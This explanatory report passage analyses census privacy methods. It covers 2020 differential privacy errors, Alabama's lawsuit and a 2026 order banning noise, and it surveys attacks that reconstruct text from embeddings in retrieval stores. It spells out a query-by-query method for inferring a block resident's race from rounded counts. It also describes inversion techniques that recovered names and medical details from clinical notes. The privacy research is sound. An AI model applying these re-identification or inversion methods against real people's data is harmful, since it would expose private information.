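| Swapping in 2010 | 0 |
| Coverage error (people missed or wrongly included) | 5.5 |
| Other errors, such as homes in the wrong place | 1.5 |

The median inhabited block has 23 residents, so the error in the uncorrected counts makes them useless for a single block. The correction removes most of this error by using more accurate information from larger areas and by ruling out negative counts. For census tracts, which receive their own measurements and contain about 4,000 people, the corrected and uncorrected counts are about equally accurate.

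But the correction also makes the remaining error less random. On average, it adds two or three people to small blocks and removes a similar number from large ones. The errors also tend to recur between runs. For block group populations, the errors in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, while for tracts the correlation is almost zero. If each error consists of a part that recurs in every run and an independent random part, the correlation equals the recurring part's share of the variance, which would be 62 percent for block groups. Kenny and colleagues square a similar correlation and get 40 percent, which understates the share under this model.

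The uncorrected counts are more useful to researchers who average over many blocks. Suppose a researcher wants the average population of 10,000 small blocks near polluted sites. An average error of 39.1 people implies a standard deviation of about 49 for bell-shaped noise. The noise in each block is independent, so the average over 10,000 blocks has a standard deviation of only 0.5 people and no bias. The corrected counts look far more accurate for individual blocks, but their average could be two or three people too high, and adding more blocks of this kind would not reduce that error. With the uncorrected counts, the researcher also knows the exact distribution of the noise and can calculate a margin of error.

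The uncorrected data doesn't help a town clerk or a map drawer, who needs one usable number for each place. A noisy count may be negative or disagree with the total for the surrounding area. Counts of Hispanic and multiracial residents are especially inaccurate before correction, because the user has to add several noisy counts to get them. Kenny and colleagues had asked for the uncorrected data in 2021 but acknowledged that it would not solve the problems of drawing maps.

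The Bureau initially refused to release the noisy counts and deleted the ones it had used to produce its August 2021 demonstration data. It published a new set for the 2010 responses in April 2023, after a lawsuit over a refused freedom-of-information request. It published the files for the 2020 Census in June 2023, long after states had drawn their new districts. The delay was hard to justify on privacy grounds, since the formal privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker sees every noisy count.

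### Comparison with the errors the census already had

The confidential file is an imperfect record of the population. The Bureau edits inconsistent answers and imputes missing ones, and these studies treat the result as the truth. According to estimates that Cianfarani and Cohen cite, the 2020 Census missed a net 3.30 percent of Black residents and 4.99 percent of Hispanic residents, and overcounted white residents by 0.66 percent. Adding blocks together does not remove errors like these. In a city with 100,000 Hispanic residents, a census would miss about 5,000 of them at the national rate, far more than the noise would change the count.

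The comparison is less favourable to the Bureau for a single block. Kenny and colleagues add the squares of the average errors in the table as a rough measure of variance. The sum for the older errors is 1.5² + 5.5² = 32.5, and the new system raises it to 56.5, an increase of about 75 percent. This figure understates the effect on the smallest blocks. Coverage error averages 14.5 people in blocks with more than 1,000 residents and 0.4 in those with fewer than ten, while the new system's error is about the same size regardless of population. Privacy protection is therefore the main source of error in very small blocks.

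Swapping was more accurate than the new system on total population because it left those counts unchanged. The two were about equally accurate on race, with typical errors of about three people per block. Swapping had the larger average bias in the biggest towns and cities, where it tended to overcount white residents and undercount others. Demographers had worked with such errors since 1990 without knowing their size, and Kenny and colleagues know of no published error figures for swapping in any of the three censuses that used it.

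That finding undercuts Muralidhar and Ruggles's verdict that the 2020 data offer "neither privacy nor accuracy". The race counts are roughly as accurate as those they replaced, and Terada and colleagues' limits on an attacker's success show that the privacy guarantee provides moderate protection. Muralidhar and Ruggles's criticism of the block totals is stronger. The Bureau had promised to keep the total and voting-age population of each block exact, as it had in 2010, but later kept only the state totals exact.

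### Alabama's lawsuit

In 2021, Alabama sued the Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau, to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy. The state argued that "intentionally flawed data" would prevent it from drawing districts of nearly equal population and from protecting minority voters. In June, three federal judges declined to block the method. They considered any harm to Alabama speculative because the Bureau had not yet released the redistricting data. Alabama dropped the case in September, after the data came out, so no court decided whether the method was lawful.

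The case did not settle which numbers the law should treat as correct. Alabama assumes that districts must have equal populations according to the confidential file. Cianfarani and Cohen think the published data should remain the only standard, and their position is stronger because nobody outside the Bureau could draw, challenge or defend a map using secret counts. The Supreme Court has also called the official data "less than perfect" while still treating them as the only basis for good-faith attempts at equality. It has allowed exceptions when better information was public, as in a 1973 case about some 18,000 people the census had counted at a naval base even though they lived elsewhere.

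A state can still balance its districts to within one person according to the published counts, but the counts are not accurate enough to make that precision real. Cohen and colleagues point out that this has always been true of the census.

### Why the two sides talked past each other

The social scientists danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy (2022), in *Differential Perspectives*, attribute much of the conflict to different beliefs about what census data are. Many users treated the published counts as facts, although the Bureau's statisticians knew they were estimates affected by missed households, imputation and swapping. In boyd and Sarathy's account, this shared picture of a precise count, which they call a "statistical imaginary", had helped give the census its authority. Differential privacy made the uncertainty visible. Users thought the Bureau was damaging good data, while its computer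 scientists thought it was being honest about error for the first time. They argue that better explanations or smaller errors would not be enough to restore trust, because the two sides also need a new common understanding of what the numbers represent.

The Bureau's timing made the dispute worse. The Bureau announced in September 2017 that it would use differential privacy and, according to *Equitable differential privacy*, formally asked users in July 2018 which data they needed. It did not release a demonstration file based on the 2010 Census until October 2019. Users could therefore influence the settings but not the choice of method, and the first data they saw were far less accurate than the final version. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that differential privacy might well be the best approach but that "the case for it has not been made".

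Still, boyd and Sarathy's explanation covers only part of the dispute. Mueller and other rural demographers had compared two sets of counts and found the new one worse for the people they study, and they were not mistaken about the nature of the data. Block totals matched the confidential file exactly in 2010 but not in 2020.

The computer scientists had good reason to distrust a method whose accuracy depended on secret settings and whose errors nobody could measure. One law required officials to provide block-level data for redistricting, and another forbade them to reveal anyone's answers. Neither law sets a privacy budget or a maximum error.

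Studies have settled that the final data are much more accurate than the early files and work well for large areas, but that the count for a single block is unreliable. They cannot settle how much error in a rural county's count of Black residents is acceptable in return for hiding the race of someone who is unlike their neighbours. This trade-off often both helps and harms the same people, because members of small local minorities are the easiest to identify and also the first to disappear from inaccurate statistics.

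People also disagree about which facts need protecting. Nagle and Kuhn, whose analysis of town funding in Tennessee is quoted by the National Academies, argue that "the number of people in a place has never been assumed private". Under their approach, the Bureau would have published exact town populations and protected only residents' characteristics. This would have prevented the funding errors in small towns, but the formal privacy guarantee would no longer have covered whether a particular person lived in a given town.

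## The 2026 US order against adding noise to statistics

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned adding noise to any statistics published by the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates the country's GDP. The ban came in an internal order, number 216-26, entitled *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). Five years earlier, the department had defended the Census Bureau's use of noise against a challenge from Alabama.

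### The text of the order

| Category | Definition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges | Preferred for every product |
| Suppression | Redacting particular values | Last resort, for cases where a law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usability |
| Noise infusion | Modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries | Banned |

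The confidentiality laws still apply, because nobody may interpret the order as conflicting with any law. If neither coarsening nor suppression can make a table safe, the agency cannot publish it. The directors of both bureaus must also work with the Department's lawyers to evaluate the laws that govern each product before its release. The Data Foundation, a non-profit that takes no side on the order, expects much of the practical effect to depend on this legal review, according to its explainer *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* (2026). It was unclear in July whether the lawyers would clear a product once or before every release.

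The definition of noise clearly fits the 2020 method but fits swapping less well, since a swap exchanges two real values and adds none. The U.S. Census Bureau nevertheless announced in August that it counts both swapping and synthetic data as noise. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) describes how the Bureau's deputy director, Michael Lachanski, defended this at a statistics conference on 2 August. He argued that swapping changes the values in protected records, and that researchers and the Bureau had classed it as noise for perhaps 20 years. Usage was less settled than he suggested, since an older Department of Commerce standard, archived in 2012, lists swapping, synthetic data and noise infusion as separate techniques.

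The Bureau still allows random rounding, in which chance decides whether a count of 3 becomes 0 or 5. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the Bureau allows it because it leaves the underlying records intact. Adding a random number to a finished count also leaves the records intact, but the Bureau prohibits that. Random rounding also needs approval for each product, and the Bureau has ruled it out for the 2030 Census.

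### Exemptions and timetable

The order applies only to new releases. The 2020 Census tables stay as they are, and the Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. Conference talks and working papers by its staff are exempt if they carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, and so are outside researchers' reports from the Bureau's secure data centres. The Bureau may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers, model small areas and test code, but not as the final protection for a published file.

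| Product | What the Bureau plans |
|---|---|
| 2030 Census | A demonstration product in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| County Business Patterns | A replacement for noise, not yet chosen |
| Job statistics built from state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues until about a dozen states revise agreements that require it |
| Quarterly Financial Report | A return to suppression |
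| Most other economic indicators | Little change, since they already use suppression |

The American Community Survey asks a sample of households about topics such as income, housing and commuting. The Bureau publishes one-year estimates for larger places and pools five years of answers for smaller ones. The next five-year file will therefore combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new methods. Jarosz and colleagues expect the first five-year file without noise to be the one that ends in 2029.

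The survey was also the first major product that the order delayed. On 4 August the Census Bureau announced that it could not yet give a date for the 2025 one-year estimates, which it normally publishes in September, because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. The Bureau published the estimates on 29 October. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), a review by the Connecticut data organisation CTData, compared a sample of tables containing small counts with those of the previous four years. It found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had cut detail from the tables.

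That was an easy test, because the main one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 residents. It also did not measure confidentiality. If the Bureau removed one form of protection and published the same detail, protection may now be weaker, but an outsider cannot tell from the tables. The five-year estimates, which cover places of every size, usually appear in December. On 4 December the Census Bureau said it was working towards a January 2027 release, so small communities cannot yet see how the order affects their data.

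### The Department's reasons

The order's stated primary objective is accurate and objective information, but it does not explain why noise is incompatible with that. Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer gave NPR a fuller reason, saying that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion—even when not mandated by law" had undermined confidence in the Department's products (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, Michigan Public). NPR asked for examples and got no reply. At the August conference, Bureau leaders added that noise is hard to explain to users, whereas anyone can see that a figure is rounded or missing.

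The law requires confidentiality, but it doesn't require noise or rounding. Whether an agency needs noise to protect confidentiality depends on how much detail it publishes. The argument about visibility is strong against swapping, because the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret, but weak against the 2020 method, because the Bureau published its code and settings.

The Data Foundation sees an advantage in coarsening because a coarsened figure is less detailed but still true. That holds for a range or a merged group, but not for a rounded count. If a table shows 5 where three people live, the number is wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the rounding rule can't correct it.

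Officials also argued that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy choice. Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, agrees, and points out that the Bureau had long presented its choice of ε as a technical matter when it was a decision about acceptable risk. Several people in the audience replied that ministers and officials may put accuracy first, but that statisticians should choose the method. The audience members have the better argument, because the Department could have set a maximum error for each kind of statistic and let the Bureau find the best way to meet it.

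### The critics' reasons

Five organisations of researchers and data users condemned the order on 17 June. Their joint statement, quoted in 404 Media's *The Trump Administration's New Census Data Rules Are a Policy Disaster*, predicted "less privacy for our personal information, or less usable data, or both". They also objected to the process. The Department treated the ban as an internal policy decision, so it invited no public comment and published no expert review. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has since asked what evidence supported the order and whether anyone consulted experts.

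The most widespread fear is that less local data will be published. The Association of Public Data Users warns in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that even county figures may be hard to publish in Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. In North Carolina, 59 percent of incorporated municipalities have no more than 2,500 residents, as Quinterno (2026) notes in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*. Researchers can apply to use the confidential records in secure centres, but a rural fire district is unlikely to. Even some specialists would struggle to work there, because tax models are poorly suited to such centres, as Johnson and Bowen explain in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*.

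Some of the order's opponents, including Jan Vink, according to APDU, had also criticised the noise in the 2020 Census. Their two positions are consistent, because they had complained that noise made counts for small places less accurate, and coarsening or suppression could remove those counts altogether.

Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that the order weakens protection because reconstruction is far easier when every figure is exact. Without noise, he writes, "attacks become trivial". He allows that coarsening and suppression can work if the statistics are few and already coarse. But rounded figures aren't exact, so his argument doesn't show how well rounding would protect a census block.

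### Rounding one small block

Rounding produces a bounded error. If a table gives counts to the nearest 5, every figure is within 2 of the true count. In the Jefferson County, Alabama, block whose 16 residents the 2010 tables exposed, twelve people are Black and four are white. The white residents are a man of about 68, a woman aged 55 to 59, and two women aged 70 to 74. An attacker might know everyone's sex and age, as in the Bureau's test with the high-quality name file, and want to learn their race.

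Suppose the Bureau publishes a table for each race, by sex and age band, and applies its old rounding rule for custom tables (0 stays 0, and 1 to 7 become 4). For men aged 67 to 69, the white table shows 4 and the Black table shows 0, so readers can still tell that the man in that band is white. The same comparison reveals the race of 13 of the 16 residents. The other three are the women aged 55 to 59, two Black and one white, and exact tables would not show which is which either. The rounding therefore hides the exact counts but does not hide any resident's race that exact tables would reveal.

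Ordinary rounding to the nearest 5 also turns 1 and 2 into 0, so every cell in these tables becomes 0. But agencies also publish overlapping totals for wider groups. In this table, counts halfway between two multiples of the rounding base round up.

| Residents | True count | Nearest 5 | Nearest 10 | Nearest 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Black | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| White | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
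| White, 67 and over | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| White, 70 and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black males under 67 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Black males 17 and over | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With rounding to the nearest 5, a figure of 5 means at least three people and a figure of 0 means at most two. So at least three white residents are 67 or over, but at most two are 70 or over. At least one white resident must therefore be 67 to 69, and the only resident in that age range is the man of 68.

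Rounding to the nearest 10 turns every count of white residents into 0, but the counts of Black residents still reveal information about the 68-year-old man's race. The attacker knows that five males in the block are under 67. The rounded count of Black males under 67 is 10, so there are at least five, which means all five males under 67 are Black. Four of them are 17 or over. The rounded count of Black males 17 or over is 0, so there are at most four, and the 68-year-old is therefore not Black.

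Both inferences work because a single person moves a count past a rounding point. If counts are equally likely to fall anywhere between rounding points, adding one person of the relevant race changes the published figure one time in five with rounding to the nearest 5, and one time in ten with rounding to the nearest 10. If the Bureau publishes counts for ten unrelated groups, each with and without a given person, the chance that at least one pair exposes that person is 89 percent with rounding to the nearest 5 and 65 percent with rounding to the nearest 10.

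An attacker who could choose the groups, as Dinur and Nissim's theorem assumes, would not need luck. With rounding to the nearest 5, the attacker asks for the number of white residents in the whole block, sees 5, and then drops residents from the group one at a time until the figure falls to 0. The last person dropped must be white, and exactly two white residents remain in the group. To test each resident dropped earlier, the attacker adds only that person to the remaining group, and the figure returns to 5 only if the person is white. To test the residents still in the group, the attacker puts back the person known to be white and removes each of the others in turn, and the figure falls only when a white resident leaves. This takes about 32 questions and identifies everyone's race with certainty.

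The method fails only if no group is large enough to reach a rounding point, so the rounding interval must be more than twice the size of the largest group. The largest racial group here has 12 members, so the Bureau would have to round to the nearest 25, and every count by race would be 0 in a block of 16 people. The interval has to grow in proportion to the population, whereas random noise needs to grow only with the square root of the population to stop Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack.

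Census users can't request arbitrary groups, so 25 is a worst case. But the example casts doubt on the claim that dropping noise makes small-area data more accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10 changes this block's Black count by 2 and its white count by 4, roughly the typical error in the 2020 block counts by race. It can also still expose the 68-year-old man. Rounding even to the nearest 25 would hardly matter for a city.

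Merging age bands loses less detail here. If every table put ages 55 to 69 in one band and ages 70 to 79 in another, each group with a white resident would also contain a Black resident of the same sex, and the attacker could no longer be sure about any of the four white residents. But adding a table for people aged 65 and over would undo this, because the only man in it is white. Other blocks would need different bands, and merging ages cannot hide the race of somebody who lives alone in a block. An agency that relies on coarsening therefore has to use the same few groups in all its tables and combine the smallest blocks with their neighbours.

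### Plans for the 2030 Census

Such cuts conflict with what states need for drawing districts. The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, has said that the Bureau still reads the confidentiality law as barring it from publishing data that would allow re-identification, including through reconstruction. If the Bureau keeps to that reading, the data will mostly lose detail. Its officials cautioned in August that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no voting-age population, and block figures for only some areas. In a Bureau test, the suppression rules of that time blanked most of the cells in modern tables. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

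The demonstration planned for 2027 could at least improve on the one before 2020. Jarosz and colleagues report that it will include a simulated version of the confidential census file, so outsiders can compare the protected tables with unprotected data and measure the errors and the success of attacks. Hart expects public feedback to inform decisions in 2028. The Bureau has not said how it will measure the remaining risk once it can no longer add up a privacy budget.

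A new administration could revoke the order before the census, but it would take office in January 2029, after those decisions. The content of the census may also change. According to Jarosz and colleagues, leaked planning documents cite the order as a reason to stop collecting race, ethnicity and sexual orientation in the main census. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) lists related proposals that the White House budget office was reviewing in October, including a citizenship question and a rule that would class noncitizens as nonresidents. Dropping the race question would prevent anyone from using the tables to infer the race of the man in Jefferson County, but also from using them to show that a district map dilutes Black votes.

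## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Each embedding in a retrieval store represents a single passage, so there are no totals to round or merge. Many operators have nevertheless treated embeddings as safe to share, because nobody can read a list of several hundred numbers. That assumption matters most when the text is stored elsewhere, since a thief who steals both the passages and their embeddings can simply read the passages. Some operators keep their documents on their own systems and send only the embeddings to a hosted database, which returns the ID numbers of the matches. An attacker at the host then has only the embeddings.

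*ctELM* (2026), a paper on decoding the embeddings of clinical trials, traces research on this risk to Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan. In 2020 they recovered more than half the words in a text from its embedding, but not their order. Later attacks have recovered short texts word for word.

### How much an embedding can hold

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so a text of 32 tokens, roughly 25 English words, takes at most about 480 bits. Real text takes fewer because some words are much more likely than others. A typical embedding consists of 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits, about 51 times that 480-bit maximum. A passage of 500 tokens takes at most 7,500 bits, less than a third of the embedding's size.

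Size alone therefore does not determine whether text can be recovered. An embedding model could capture a text's meaning but discard its exact wording. Only experiments can show how much of the wording survives.

An embedding of 32 tokens has 24 numbers per token, close to the 25 independent statistics per resident in the 2010 Census. The parallel is loose because census counts are sums, which a solver can work backwards from. A neural network's output has no such simple form, so attackers have to rely on trained guesses and search.

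### Guessing, re-embedding and correcting

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov et al., 2023) presented Vec2Text, a method that made exact recovery possible. The attacker needs an embedding and the ability to run the model that produced it on any text. The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains a language model to predict each text from its embedding. Given the target embedding, the trained model produces a first guess, which tends to have the right subject but the wrong details.

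The attacker then embeds the guess and compares the result with the target. A second language model, the corrector, receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a new guess. The attacker embeds that one too, and repeats the process up to 50 times. One of Morris and colleagues' examples is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass:

| Version | Born | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity to target |
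|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| Second | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Third | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Fourth | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The fourth version is identical to the original. The third lacks only a comma.

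The main test used 32-token texts from Wikipedia and GTR-base, an openly available embedding model. None of the attack's first guesses was exactly right, but after 50 rounds of correction 40.6 percent were. Keeping the eight most promising guesses at every round, instead of one, raised the rate to 92 percent. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the published attack models and reported 94 percent. Training the attack models took about two days on four graphics processors. Embedding five million passages with OpenAI's model would have cost about $35 at 2023 prices.

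The method depends heavily on re-embedding each guess. In a separate test with one guess per round, Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that was not given the embedding of its latest guess. It recovered 4.2 percent of the texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52 percent for the full version. An operator whose embedding model is private is therefore much safer from this attack, but most operators use one of a few models that anybody can download or pay for.

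Attackers can also check a guess by re-embedding it, whereas outsiders attacking the census needed some true answers for comparison. A guess whose embedding matches the target exactly is almost certainly the original text, because Morris and colleagues found no sign that different texts with the same embedding were a problem. A near match is much weaker evidence, since the second version of the sentence about Gass scored 0.99 with the wrong birthday and the wrong town.

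### What counts as recovery

Exact match is the strictest measure, and most of the others score the overlap in words. Token F1 combines precision P, the share of the reconstruction's tokens that occur in the original, with recall R, the share of the original's tokens that occur in the reconstruction:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Researchers usually multiply it by 100. It ignores word order, whereas ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. BLEU counts matching runs of consecutive words, so it is more sensitive to phrasing.

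A reconstruction can score high on word overlap and still get a crucial fact wrong. If the original reads "patient tested positive for HIV" and the reconstruction reads "patient tested negative for HIV", four of the five words match, so F1 and ROUGE-L are both 80 even though the test result is reversed.

Morris and colleagues therefore also counted the names their attack recovered. They used notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified hospital records, in a version where other researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. They had trained the attack model on Wikipedia.

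| Recovered correctly | First guess | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| First name | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| Last name | 27.8% | 95.3% |
| Full name | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| Entire note | 0% | 26.0% |

The attacker recovered the full name in nearly nine notes out of ten but the whole note in only about one in four. A reconstruction can also get the name wrong and still reveal medical information. One note names Rhona Arntson and mentions an infant with a breathing tube. The reconstruction calls her Rhona Arpson, so it fails on both the full name and the exact text, yet it reveals the infant's condition. Across all the notes, the attack was best at recovering general words such as "arrived" and "transferred" and worst at recovering detailed descriptions, including terms such as "hypoxic".

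### Commercial embedding models

Morris and colleagues also attacked text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial model from OpenAI. They recovered 60.9 percent of 32-token web passages exactly, but only 8 percent of passages that averaged 81 tokens. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested two newer commercial models, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained Vec2Text on 8.8 million web passages and tried it on 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long, or about a dozen words. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

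| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The instructions are requests that people might type to a chatbot, not patient records. Elaasar and Lopes selected the health-related ones by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine". Many may follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of", in which case the attack would have little to recover except the disease. The 47.4 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to a clinic's letters. A language model wrote the paraphrases by rewording the general instructions. Unusual phrasing may be harder to recover, which would explain their lower scores, but the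 experiment did not isolate the cause.

These rates are far below 92 percent partly because Elaasar and Lopes searched much less, allowing five corrections and keeping one guess at each round. Morris and colleagues' rate on GTR-base more than doubled when they kept eight guesses. A more thorough attack could therefore achieve higher rates than those in the table. The table also rests on one training run per model, so small differences mean little.

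OpenAI's model was the most exposed in all five rows. Each of its embeddings has 1,536 numbers, twice as many as GTR-base's, but the models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the reason. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 61 hours with five graphics processors.

### Attacks that need less access

Vec2Text requires millions of texts paired with their embeddings, and it must keep querying the embedding model during the attack. Other researchers have tried to remove one or both of these requirements.

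Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) cut the number of pairs to about 1,000 with *ALGEN*. The attacker first trains a text generator on 150,000 public texts and the embeddings that the attacker's own model gives them. The remaining task is to translate the victim's embeddings into those of the attacker's model. For this the attacker needs about 1,000 texts along with the victim model's embeddings of them, from a leak or from a brief period of access. The attacker embeds the same texts again, then finds the matrix W that minimises the sum of

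‖e_A − e_V W‖²

over all the pairs, where e_V is the victim's embedding of a text and e_A is the attacker's. This takes one step of standard algebra. From then on, the attacker can multiply any stolen embedding by W and decode the result without using the victim's model again.

In a test on 200 web texts, text reconstructed from two OpenAI models' embeddings had a ROUGE-L score of about 41, compared with 7 for random vectors. The generator scored only 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, which needed no translation, so much of the remaining error came from the generator. Names, dates, numbers and similar details were recovered less well than general wording. For OpenAI embeddings, the F1 score for these details was 22 overall, with 34 for organisations and 14 for dates.

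Chen and colleagues also describe an attack with a single pair as partially successful, because it scored about 10. That is hardly better than random vectors, and their own formula explains why. With one pair, W turns every embedding e into

(e · e_V / ‖e_V‖²) e_A,

which is always a multiple of the same vector, e_A. The decoded text can therefore depend very little on which embedding the attacker stole.

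Zero-shot inversion needs no text-embedding pairs, but the attacker must be able to run the victim's embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes the method. An ordinary language model proposes continuations of a text, one token at a time, and the attacker keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. A correction model then predicts the original text from the resulting candidates. The researchers trained the correction model once, on reconstructions from a single embedding model, and it also improved reconstructions from three others. On 32-token web passages, the token F1 was between 50 and 60.

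For GTR-base, correction raised the token F1 from 32 to 54 but lowered the cosine similarity to the target from 0.94 to 0.87. The corrected texts shared more words with the originals, but their embeddings were further from the target.

Zhang and colleagues present the method as needing far fewer queries than Vec2Text, but this holds only when there are few targets. With 30 partial texts and 30 possible continuations of each, one pass over 32 tokens requires embedding about 28,000 candidates. Nine passes take about 250,000 queries for one stolen embedding. By about the twentieth target, the attacker would have used five million queries, as many as Vec2Text needs for training.

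*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number to about 2,180 short queries per target. Its attacker also starts without any pairs. The attacker screens candidates with their own embedding model and sends only the most promising to the victim's model. They use each reply to improve a translation matrix like ALGEN's, fitting a new one for each target. On web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text achieved a ROUGE-L of 26, compared with 15 for ALGEN and 9 for Vec2Text.

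This comparison favours Zero2Text because Kim and colleagues gave each rival only 1,000 pairs from the victim's model, made from a different kind of text, whereas Morris and colleagues had trained Vec2Text on millions. The result supports Zero2Text for an attacker with little data, but an attacker who can train on millions of pairs would recover far more with Vec2Text.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) uses masked diffusion to recover text from embeddings. The attacker uses the victim's model only before the attack, to embed two million texts for training a small network, so a provider who blocks the attacker after a breach would be too late to stop it. The network starts with 32 blanks and fills them all in together, refining the whole text over eight steps. It got between 75 and 81 percent of tokens right, depending on the embedding model.

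Getting 81 percent of tokens right is different from recovering 81 percent of texts in full. If errors were independent, the chance of recovering every token in a 32-token text would be 0.813³², or about 1 in 750. Errors usually cluster, so the real rate is probably higher, but it could still be a small fraction of 81 percent.

### Embeddings from an unknown model

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares reconstruction attacks by what the attacker must have, and finds that all of them need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed vec2vec to need neither. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, they consider an attacker who has a large collection of embeddings, doesn't know which model produced them, and knows only that the texts are in English.

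Vec2vec relies on the conjecture that different embedding models arrange texts in much the same pattern. If texts about parental leave lie near texts about sick pay in one model's space, they probably do so in another's. An attacker could then fit one pattern onto the other without knowing which points correspond. Vec2vec trains neural networks to translate vectors in both directions between the two spaces. The training rewards translated vectors that another network can't distinguish from real ones and that return to their original values when translated back. It also rewards preserving the similarities between texts.

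To test the translation, Jha and colleagues embedded 8,192 texts with two models, translated the first model's vectors, and checked whether each translated vector was closest to the second model's vector for the same text. For questions and answers based on Wikipedia, the kind of text used in training, it was closest between 82 and 100 percent of the time. For hospital records, when the two models belonged to different families, the rate was between 1 and 60 percent. Random guessing would find the match about 0.01 percent of the time.

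The translated vectors also revealed some diagnoses. For each hospital record, the attacker listed the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions and succeeded if at least one was correct. An attacker who knew the model succeeded for 76 to 100 percent of records. With vec2vec and models from different families, the rate was 9 to 36 percent, compared with 3 to 20 percent for untranslated vectors. When the models came from the same family, untranslated vectors gave a higher rate than translated ones in all six comparisons, in one case 83 percent versus 68 percent.

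Jha and colleagues then ran zero-shot inversion on the translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pair of models, 80 percent of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email, as judged by a language model. One recovered the subject of a message about an expense report awaiting approval. With only 50 emails, chance could shift the 80 percent figure by about 11 percentage points either way.

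In these experiments, the attacker had more than a stolen database. Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million embeddings of Wikipedia-based text from the supposedly unknown model and a million embeddings of other such text from a known model. They then applied it to hospital records and emails. Someone who stole only a clinic's embeddings would normally need access to the model that produced them to get a million more for Wikipedia text. The results for hospital records and emails are therefore weak evidence of what such a thief could recover.

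The method also needs a large collection of embeddings. In one test, 81 percent of translations were closest to the right text with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model, but only 1 percent were with 10,000. Hiding the model's name may therefore protect a small store reasonably well, at least against this attack. It would do little if the thief could use the length of the vectors to narrow the possible models to a few and try each one.

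### Longer passages and unfamiliar subjects

Passages in a retrieval store are often several hundred tokens long. Morris and colleagues tested passages of up to 128 tokens, and most of the other measurements used 32. The Morris results for OpenAI's older model suggest that exact recovery becomes rare well before passages reach their usual length. If each token were as hard to recover in an 81-token passage as in a 32-token one, the exact-match rate would have fallen from 60.9 to 28 percent. It fell to 8 percent, even though the attacker used a separately trained model for each length. If the loss per token stayed the same as at 81 tokens, an attacker would recover a 400-token passage exactly about four times in a million.

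Word overlap, measured by token F1, falls more slowly. The table gives Vec2Text's scores on the same OpenAI model in the original study and in Seputis and colleagues' replication. The attack model had trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens.

| Texts | Average tokens | First guess | After correction | After correction, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 15.7 | 73.8 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
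| Web passages | 72.1 | 54.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Passages for checking climate claims | 73.4 | 49.3 | 82.6 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia passages | 94.7 | 47.1 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
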